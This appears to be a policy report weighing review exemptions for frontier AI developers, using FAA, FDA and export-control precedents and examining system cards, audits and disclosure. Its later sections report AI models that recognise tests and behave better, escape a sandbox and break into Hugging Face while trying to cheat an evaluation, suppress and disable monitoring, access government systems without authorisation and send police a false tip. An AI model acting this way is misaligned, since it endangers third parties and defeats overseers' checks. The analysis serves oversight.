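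One of the seven exceptions in the FDA's proposal resembles the test for minor AI updates in the previous section. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) notes that a company would not have to notify the FDA again about a use the agency had already considered without raising questions. The exception would not apply if the substance's identity, manufacturing process or conditions of use differed significantly from those in the original notice. An AI exemption should keep the duty to notify, whatever else it waives, because without it officials may not know which models to worry about.

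### Aircraft: the FAA and Boeing

Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets units inside manufacturers do part of its certification work. Boeing's unit consists of Boeing employees, who are supposed to represent the FAA when they judge whether a design meets the agency's rules. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to an inspector general's audit described in Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

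That work included the flight controls. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crew lost control. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

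*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most critical account. It shows why a good record with older aircraft was a poor guide to the MAX. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and most of what regulators knew about the 737 was still true of it, but the dangerous part, MCAS, was new. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer certification and more pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to this.

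AI developers could do something similar by presenting a new ability as a small extension of an old one. The template clause for proven developers guards against this by having officials compare the models.

Boeing also withheld important information. Its test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee's staff thought it inexcusable that Boeing had withheld this, but acknowledged that no rule required it to share the information. In a separate 2020 report, the inspector general found that Boeing had not told the FAA about "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes to MCAS (American Machinist, *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, 2020).

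The FAA shares the blame. According to the House report, managers sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in a 2021 audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the delegation scheme didn't make Boeing's unit independent enough.

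Opponents of government review could fairly point out that the FAA reviewed the MAX and that the review failed. The Senate Commerce Committee even found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests during recertification after the crashes. An AI agency that relied on developers for information and expertise could fail in the same way. But the audit's findings suggest that the FAA failed largely because it had lost the ability to check what Boeing told it, and a wider exemption would have left it with even less information.

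Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA has to approve the individuals who act for it inside a company, and it can't delegate certain safety findings until it has checked the assumptions about pilot behavior. The Act kept delegation but required the FAA to do more of the assessment of new risks itself.

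The FAA had also taken back Boeing's narrower power to issue airworthiness certificates. Each new aircraft needs one before delivery to confirm that it is safe to operate. The FAA withdrew this power for the 737 MAX in 2019, and manufacturing faults led it to do the same for the 787 in 2022. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026).

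In September 2025 the FAA began to return Boeing's authority to issue certificates for new aircraft. The FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would certify some aircraft in alternating weeks, which would free its inspectors to watch the assembly work. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own. It let Boeing certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, while FAA inspections and audits continued.

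This is the best test of trust in any of the five fields, because the FAA compared a company's decisions with its own on similar products before it stopped checking them itself. It had many to compare, since eight months at 38 aircraft a month comes to about 300, although the arrangement covered only some of them. The announcement gives no figures from the comparison, and the FAA should publish them because it has a history of deferring to Boeing.

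The test also has little to do with new designs. Airways (2026) notes that Boeing has regained the power to certify individual aircraft, but not to recertify the MAX and 787 designs. A factory that built its last hundred aircraft correctly will probably build the next one correctly. Officials can infer much less from that record about how an untried flight-control system will behave, and a new frontier model is more like the untried system.

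### Export control: Validated End-Users

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created the Validated End-User programme in 2007. American companies and their foreign customers normally need a licence before certain sensitive equipment can go to China. The programme lets suppliers ship listed items to an approved factory under a general authorisation instead of applying for a licence.

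A committee with members from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce decides which companies qualify. It considers whether a company has kept to civilian work and obeyed export rules, and whether it will accept visits from American officials. The bureau publishes each company's approved facilities and the items they may receive. A good record at one factory therefore doesn't let a company import whatever it likes to another.

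The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix show how a firm can lose validated end-user (VEU) status. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave both companies a waiver for their Chinese factories. In 2023 it gave them longer-lasting permission by updating their entries in the VEU programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said at the time that it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole, Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025).

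Two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew validated end-user status from one Samsung plant and two SK hynix plants, effective 31 December 2025, in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). In the notice, the bureau attributes the decision to the committee and accuses neither company of breaking the rules. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities Owned by Samsung* (2025) reports that the bureau had begun to call the whole programme a "loophole" because it let certain foreign firms send chipmaking equipment to China without a specific licence.

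Officials extended the exemption partly to protect supplies and ended it when policy changed, so the episode provides almost no evidence about whether a good record predicts good conduct. It does show that a trusted firm can lose its status while behaving well. An AI developer that expected this would have less reason to spend years earning an exemption. A list of grounds for revocation and a right of appeal would give it some protection.

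Revoking an exemption also brings back the work it had saved. The bureau expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year. It estimated that applicants would spend 495 hours filling them in, and its own staff would then have to assess them. If an AI agency had cut its team of evaluators because most developers were exempt, and then had to withdraw the exemptions at once, it could not easily test all their models.

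### Where trust held and where it failed

| Exemption | What it waives | Basis for trust | How a firm loses it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known seasoned issuers | SEC review before a securities sale | Size and a year of timely reports | Late reports, certain crimes or fraud orders, unless the SEC grants a waiver | In use since 2005; the SEC proposes to widen access |
| FDA Pre-Cert | Part of the review of each product | Appraisal of the company | The pilot never granted an exemption | Ended in 2022; appraisals could not replace key product reviews |
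| GRAS ingredients | FDA approval and notice | The company's own safety conclusion | The FDA rejects the conclusion, usually after sale | FDA proposes mandatory notice |
| Boeing's design certification | Direct FAA checks on much of the design | Expertise and a unit acting for the FAA | The FAA limits or withdraws delegation | Two crashes; tighter limits from 2020 |
| Boeing's airworthiness certificates | FAA sign-off on each new aircraft | Eight months of comparison with the FAA | The FAA withdraws authority, as in 2019 and 2022 | Authority returned in July 2026 |
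| Validated End-Users | Separate export licences | Government vetting of the company and site | A committee removes the company | Three chip plants removed with no stated misconduct |

The two exemptions with the strongest case for having worked are automatic registration for securities and Boeing's authority to issue certificates for individual aircraft, though the aircraft decision is only a few months old. In both cases, people outside the company keep producing evidence about it after the exemption begins. Auditors and investors examine a company's accounts whether or not the SEC reviewed its last offering, and FAA inspectors are still in Boeing's factories. With tara flour and MCAS, regulators depended on the company to tell them there was something new to examine.

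Past results also have to be relevant to the check being waived. The FAA could compare Boeing's judgement with its own on hundreds of similar aircraft. No regulator had comparable evidence for a new control system, and the FDA's appraisals never gave it enough confidence to skip the clinical and cybersecurity reviews. Automatic registration is a partial exception, since each offering can differ greatly from the last, but there the law can make the company repay investors if its statements were false.

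The power to withdraw an exemption helps only if officials discover a problem in time. In 2019, the FAA took away Boeing's authority to certify individual MAX aircraft, after both crashes. The SEC can usually wait until after a fraud to act because much of the harm is financial, but an agency that reviews frontier models usually can't wait until after the harm.

These conditions favour lighter treatment for small updates and cheaper versions of a reviewed model, provided that the agency keeps testing some of them itself. A developer might release dozens of these in a year, enough to compare its results with the agency's. The case for exempting the developer's next flagship model is much weaker. Boeing had decades of experience with the 737 when it added MCAS, but the FAA could not predict from that experience what the new software would do when a sensor failed.

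## How reliable developers' reports about themselves are

The FAA did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, partly because Boeing had told it too little. An agency that exempted an AI developer from review would similarly depend on the developer's own reports. AI companies have now published enough system cards and had enough accidents for outsiders to judge how far an agency could rely on such reports.

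A report can mislead people without containing a lie. A company might describe its tests accurately but leave out a bad result or a whole category of danger. Or it might report everything it found and still be wrong, because its tests were too weak to show what the model could do. Most of the problems on record so far look like omissions or honest mistakes, though there are also serious accusations of deception, on which no court has yet ruled. Whether a company meant to mislead matters less for exempting it from review than for punishing it, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer was mistaken in good faith.

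### When the card comes out

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, though it called the model its most capable yet. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics believed this broke promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a short card later that month, after the public had been using the model for weeks.

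Anthropic did better in May 2025, when it released Claude 4 with a 122-page card. OpenAI published cards with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Thinking in March. But it has also sold more powerful "Pro" versions of its models with no card of their own. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, looked for published safety results on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro and found none. They noticed the gap by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary GPT-5.2. The Pro version scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures without tools, about the same as Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 scored with tools.

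| Model | Released | System card at release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | None |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | None of its own |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None of its own |

In none of these cases did the developer publish the card before the release, when outsiders could still have pointed out a missing test.

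After readers objected, Mahajan and the co-author corrected part of their argument. A Pro version is probably the ordinary model with software that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best. One reader thought OpenAI's view was that if the underlying model is safe to release, anything built on it must be safe too. That is reasonable if the original tests covered the strongest way of running the model. But OpenAI tested the biological abilities of GPT-5's Pro version separately, because extra attempts could raise the score and the ordinary model was already close to the "High" risk level in OpenAI's framework.

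SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a report for each new model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as that report, according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. It isn't clear whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed one. OpenAI lists it as a separate model and charges much more for it, but it probably has the same weights as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which did have a system card.

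In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported this as a possible breach of SB 53.

Some developers also seem to have missed a binding duty to publish in the European Union. The AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based, to publish a summary of the training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, appeared five days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The group had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing, about a third of those it expected. Its count is preliminary and concerns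 training data, not dangerous capabilities. Still, if a company misses a fairly simple disclosure, an agency has some reason to doubt that it will make harder ones on time.

Even a card published on release day comes too late if the company's own staff already use the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits OpenAI as the only company to disclose how its external tests relate to internal use. OpenAI said outsiders had finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use". The other companies, which made no such disclosure, may have done the same or worse.

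### What an outsider can check

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The latest edition, from 2025, covers thirteen companies. Seven submitted reports on a flagship model, and the Index's staff wrote reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

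Some of the fall may come from changes to the Index, which added new indicators and assessed several companies for the first time. Those changes less easily explain the lowest scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about the risks of their models or what they did to reduce them. It concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

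An agency couldn't use these scores to decide whom to exempt. IBM earned its 95 for Granite 3.3, which is far less capable than frontier models, and the Index measures openness about subjects such as training data and environmental effects as well as safety. It also scored Claude 4, Grok 3 and OpenAI's o3, which stronger models have since replaced.

The AI Safety Index is newer and focuses on safety, with seven experts grading nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. No company got more than a C+ overall. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while the other four failed. One reviewer criticized companies for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for not explaining how they chose which risks to test. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its evaluations.

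The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A C+ from the institute is therefore based on what a company has published about its practices, its answers to a survey, and what reporters have uncovered. A company that wrote a careful but false account of its testing could get a fairly good grade.

To check a safety claim, a reader has to know why the test result supports it. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain this. Their models often did well on tests of biological and hacking skill, yet the companies concluded, without explaining why, that the models weren't too dangerous.

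Suppose a company reports that its model answered 60% of the questions on a virology test, and its framework requires extra safeguards for models that give "meaningful help" to a novice. A reader can't tell whether a score of 60% meets that threshold, so they can't check whether the safeguards are required. This was still a problem in 2026, when the AI Safety Index urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

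A long system card may contain little outside evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 pages on Anthropic's tests for the most serious risks in the 122-page card for Claude 4, and about two on external evaluations. Nearly everything readers learned about the model from the card came from the company selling it, though two pages can hold an important finding.

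Redactions also make developers' reports harder to assess. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, provided they describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. Published test questions about weapons might help somebody build one, and later models might learn the answers in training, which would spoil the test. But the details most worth hiding, such as how far a model got with planning a pathogen, are often the ones a reader needs to judge the company's conclusion.

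An agency with the power to demand the full version can read it if the company cooperates. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging in part that the company did not cooperate. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

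### Whether the tests find what the model can do

A developer can publish every result in full and still understate the danger, if its tests fail to bring out what the model can do. Researchers call this weak elicitation. The benchmark scores that Mahajan and the co-author collected show how large the effect can be. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, each model did much better when it could use tools such as web search:

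| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 42.7% | 58.7% | 16.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 points |

Gemini ranked first without tools and last with them. The ranking is rough because the companies didn't all supply the same tools, but testing GPT-5.4 Pro only without tools would have underestimated it by 16 points. The test covers academic knowledge, but there is no reason to think that tests of dangerous knowledge avoid this problem.

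Safety training can hide an ability too. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a test about them, but a user may later get past the refusals. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse. The AI Safety Index credits the leading companies with doing this and criticises xAI for weak efforts to elicit its models' abilities.

The most realistic test of whether a model helps people do harm is a human uplift trial. Researchers give one group access to the model, give another group only ordinary sources such as the internet, and compare how well the two groups do on a task related to making a weapon. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship models it assessed. These trials are slow and expensive, and a company that releases a new model every few months has little time for them. Without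 one, the company has to guess from the model's scores on written tests how much it would help a real person in a laboratory.

Thorough elicitation can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from attacking networks, so that it could accurately measure how well they could hack. Some of the models then escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Leaving the filters on would have been safer but would have produced a misleadingly low score.

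Accurate figures can also mislead when a company reports them selectively. Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 45% or more on a test of 100 questions, and a new model has an even chance of getting each question right. The model would score below 45% on about 14% of runs. If the company runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score, its chance of publishing a score below 45% rises to about 52% (1 − 0.864⁵ ≈ 0.52). Readers who don't know about the other four runs would wrongly take such a score to mean that the model doesn't need the extra safeguards.

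There is no proof that a leading developer has run a safety test and withheld the result because it was unfavorable. The documented omissions cover whole subjects. Meta left out tests of manipulation and xAI published no data on automated AI research, according to the AI Safety Index. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on a selection of capability benchmarks but gave no safety results for it. In each case, outsiders can't tell whether the company didn't run the tests or ran them and disliked the results.

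### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training two models to avoid covert misconduct, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. The researchers found evidence that this belief itself reduced the misconduct, so it may explain part of the improvement.

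OpenAI and Apollo published the 0.4% figure along with the doubt about it, which readers need to interpret the figure. A company could have published the figure alone without saying anything false.

Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to evaluate. According to the system card published in February 2026, the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore didn't expect to learn much about how the model really behaves without designing new experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, since it could have left Apollo out of the card and few people would have noticed.

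In the Hugging Face attack, the models knew they were being tested and tried to pass by cheating. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the evaluation's answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. An honest developer's report can therefore be wrong because a model cheated and looked more capable than it is, or because it spotted the test, behaved well as a result, and looked safer than it is.

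Better monitoring might catch such behaviour, but models can interfere with monitoring too. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The Associated Press reported both findings in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The findings also mean that a developer's count of its own incidents is probably a minimum, because it can report only those its monitoring detected.

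Developers' tests still have value, and outside evaluators have sometimes reached the same conclusions. In August 2025 METR agreed with OpenAI that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, by copying itself beyond human control or by sabotaging its developer. But METR relied on OpenAI's assurances for some facts about the model, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. METR's agreement is still evidence for OpenAI's conclusions, but it is weaker than agreement from evaluators who could publish whatever they found. Government testers are more independent and sometimes have more access to secret information.

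### When a developer changes its promise

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy also relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports that the company publishes.

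A promise to pause regardless of competitors is valuable mainly because it binds the company when the promise is hardest to keep, and Anthropic's new policy makes an exception for roughly that situation. The argument for the change is serious, because if Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, the most capable models would soon come from companies that might be less careful, and the public would be no safer. But this was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge.

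Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the AI Safety Index. So ARI's charge that the leading developers have gone back on their commitments has some support, at least on pausing. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

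Anthropic made no false statement in any of this. It published the new policy, and anyone could compare it with the old one. But if an agency had exempted Anthropic from review in January 2026, partly because of its promise to pause, the promise would have been gone by March, with no violation for an auditor to find. An exemption based on a framework would have to end, or at least be reconsidered, whenever the company weakened the part the agency had relied on.

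The frameworks also give the executives who wrote them a lot of discretion. The Index's reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on whether safeguards are sufficient. They couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the agreement of its top managers. An agency reading such a framework would know which tests the company planned to run, but not who would make the company act on a bad result.

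### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 was about what OpenAI's safety framework meant. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as its first model to reach "High" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires models at that level to have safeguards meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and argued that SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework.

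OpenAI denied any violation, calling the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and saying it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

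OpenAI's reply has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on tests of something related. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work, so a finding that the new one lacked autonomy needs good evidence. Second, OpenAI explained its reading of the framework only in the card for the model it was releasing, although it could have amended the framework first if the wording was unclear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who read the documents, didn't think the wording was ambiguous.

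On the other hand, OpenAI published its interpretation on the day of release, which allowed the Midas Project to attack it. A company that wanted to hide a violation would be unlikely to have drawn attention to the clause. It is more accurate to accuse OpenAI of reading an unclear promise in its own favor than of lying.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation in February, and no official finding on the complaint seems to have become public since. The penalty could run into millions of dollars if the state took the case and won. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it, and lets the company change the plan when it likes. Even this modest duty is hard to enforce when the company that wrote the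 plan also decides what it means.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to dates the company later gave. The incident is a test of whether developers tell the public when something goes wrong. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated part of the company's network that connected to the outside only through a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face.

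Hugging Face detected the break-in, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were responsible, and told the public the next day. However honest OpenAI was, it could not have disclosed the attack in any report before 20 July.

OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The company had known about a gap in its supervision and kept testing anyway.

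SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED explains that the law requires companies to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly exempts the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Even when a company must report, it reports only to the state, and the public may not hear about the incident. OpenAI could have fixed the sandbox quietly without breaking any reporting rule, although Hugging Face had already announced that it had been attacked.

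In September, after reviewing its models' past activity, OpenAI disclosed that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes the company as saying that it had notified the affected organisations and published its findings. Press reports on 23 September described an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions that breach. Four nonprofits brought the suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

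According to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. If so, someone who read everything OpenAI published would still have underestimated how often its containment failed. How serious these failures were depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control, which could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one attacking another company. The state says OpenAI has refused to provide the details that would settle this.

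California also accuses OpenAI of deceiving people with assurances that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring, and alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. The state sued under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. That is a fair point about the incidents, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's assurances were untrue. A court deciding that charge would have to establish what OpenAI's staff knew when the company gave the assurances. The assurances were a mistake if staff believed the monitoring worked, but at best incomplete if they knew about the gap and left it out.

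Anthropic's incidents look more like errors in setting up tests. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. One of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. The evaluations dated back to April, so about three months could have passed between a breach and the announcement. In October, officials said that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had one of the most detailed safety frameworks in the industry throughout this period, but it still ran evaluations against real targets by mistake.

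### Disclosures against the company's interest

Developers have volunteered a lot of this information. OpenAI announced on 20 July that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. After the Hugging Face attack, it published a technical report along with independent ones. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". A company that cared only about its image would not have described the attack this way. California's complaint draws heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures.

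This is good evidence that the company doesn't hide everything, which an agency should consider when deciding how far to trust it, but it is weaker evidence that the company discloses everything important. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and security researchers might eventually have traced the agents to OpenAI. The disclosures about the SEC and the Census Bureau are better evidence of OpenAI's honesty because they came from a review of its own records, though the attack two months earlier had made such a review almost unavoidable.

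Voluntary disclosure also makes it hard to compare companies. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Other companies could have had such failures too, since the law didn't require them to tell anyone. Meta later said that it had found break-ins by its own systems. An exemption for developers with a clean record would therefore have favoured Meta over OpenAI and Anthropic that month, only because Meta hadn't yet found or announced its incidents.

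## Whether audits and penalties can make self-reports dependable

Meta looked safer than OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 because it had announced no failures. The standard economic theory of disclosure predicts that silence should make a company look worse. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, firms will reveal everything they know about their products even if no law requires it, because customers take silence as bad news. Those conditions don't currently hold for frontier AI, though audits and penalties might create some of them.

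### Why silence should count against a firm

Suppose AI models have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and only a model's developer knows its score. A developer can prove its score or keep quiet, but it can't lie. If everyone keeps quiet, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer with a higher score gains by publishing. Customers then know that the silent developers score between 0 and 50, and they assume 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing, and the assumed score falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer with a score above 0 gains by publishing.

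The argument that an agency can treat every gap in a frontier model's system card as a bad result depends on customers being able to check what the developer publishes. If they can't, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that careful developers then spend more on safety and get no credit for it.

Unravelling also requires customers to know that the firm has a result to reveal. Suppose a quarter of developers never ran the test, and outsiders can't tell which ones. A developer with a bad score can then hide among them. Unravelling stops at a score of about 33. Half of the silent models are untested and average 50, while the other half have bad scores and average about 17, so customers assume 33, and a developer with a score of 20 does better by saying nothing. The economist Ronald Dye analysed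 this kind of case in 1985. It fits the gaps in system cards well, since outsiders can't tell a test that a company skipped from one whose result it disliked.

A gap in a developer's disclosure may also be a redaction that only protects a trade secret. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes a solution that she and two colleagues proposed in 2023. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained and tested them and what risks they knew of. Because the agency would keep this information confidential, developers could not cite trade secrecy as a reason to withhold it, and they would face penalties for fraud or omissions.

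Even if customers could check everything, many would have little reason to punish silence about catastrophic risks. A software company that buys a coding model loses nothing when somebody else uses the same model to attack a hospital. An agency that grants exemptions could punish that silence by publishing a list of required results and treating any missing result as a failure, which would mean a full review. Financial auditors already do something similar, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors also draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

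This rule would make it pointless to hide a result on the list. The agency would still need someone to check that the results were genuine and that the tests were good enough.

### What auditors can find

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" broadly, to cover both testing a developer's models and checking its conduct. They define four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much auditors can see and how much they must take on trust. Several of the paper's more than forty co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from demand for audits, but Brundage and colleagues are frank about what audits miss.

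| Level | Length | What it can catch | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Hidden systems or training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
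| 3 (high) | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at level 1 and might reach level 2 by mid-2026. They recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The two highest levels were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 if large investments began soon.

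At level 1, auditors accept most of what the developer tells them without checking it, so an agency that exempted a developer after such an audit would still be relying mostly on the developer's word. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They might well catch a developer that ran a test five times and published only the lowest score, if the logs they sampled included those runs.

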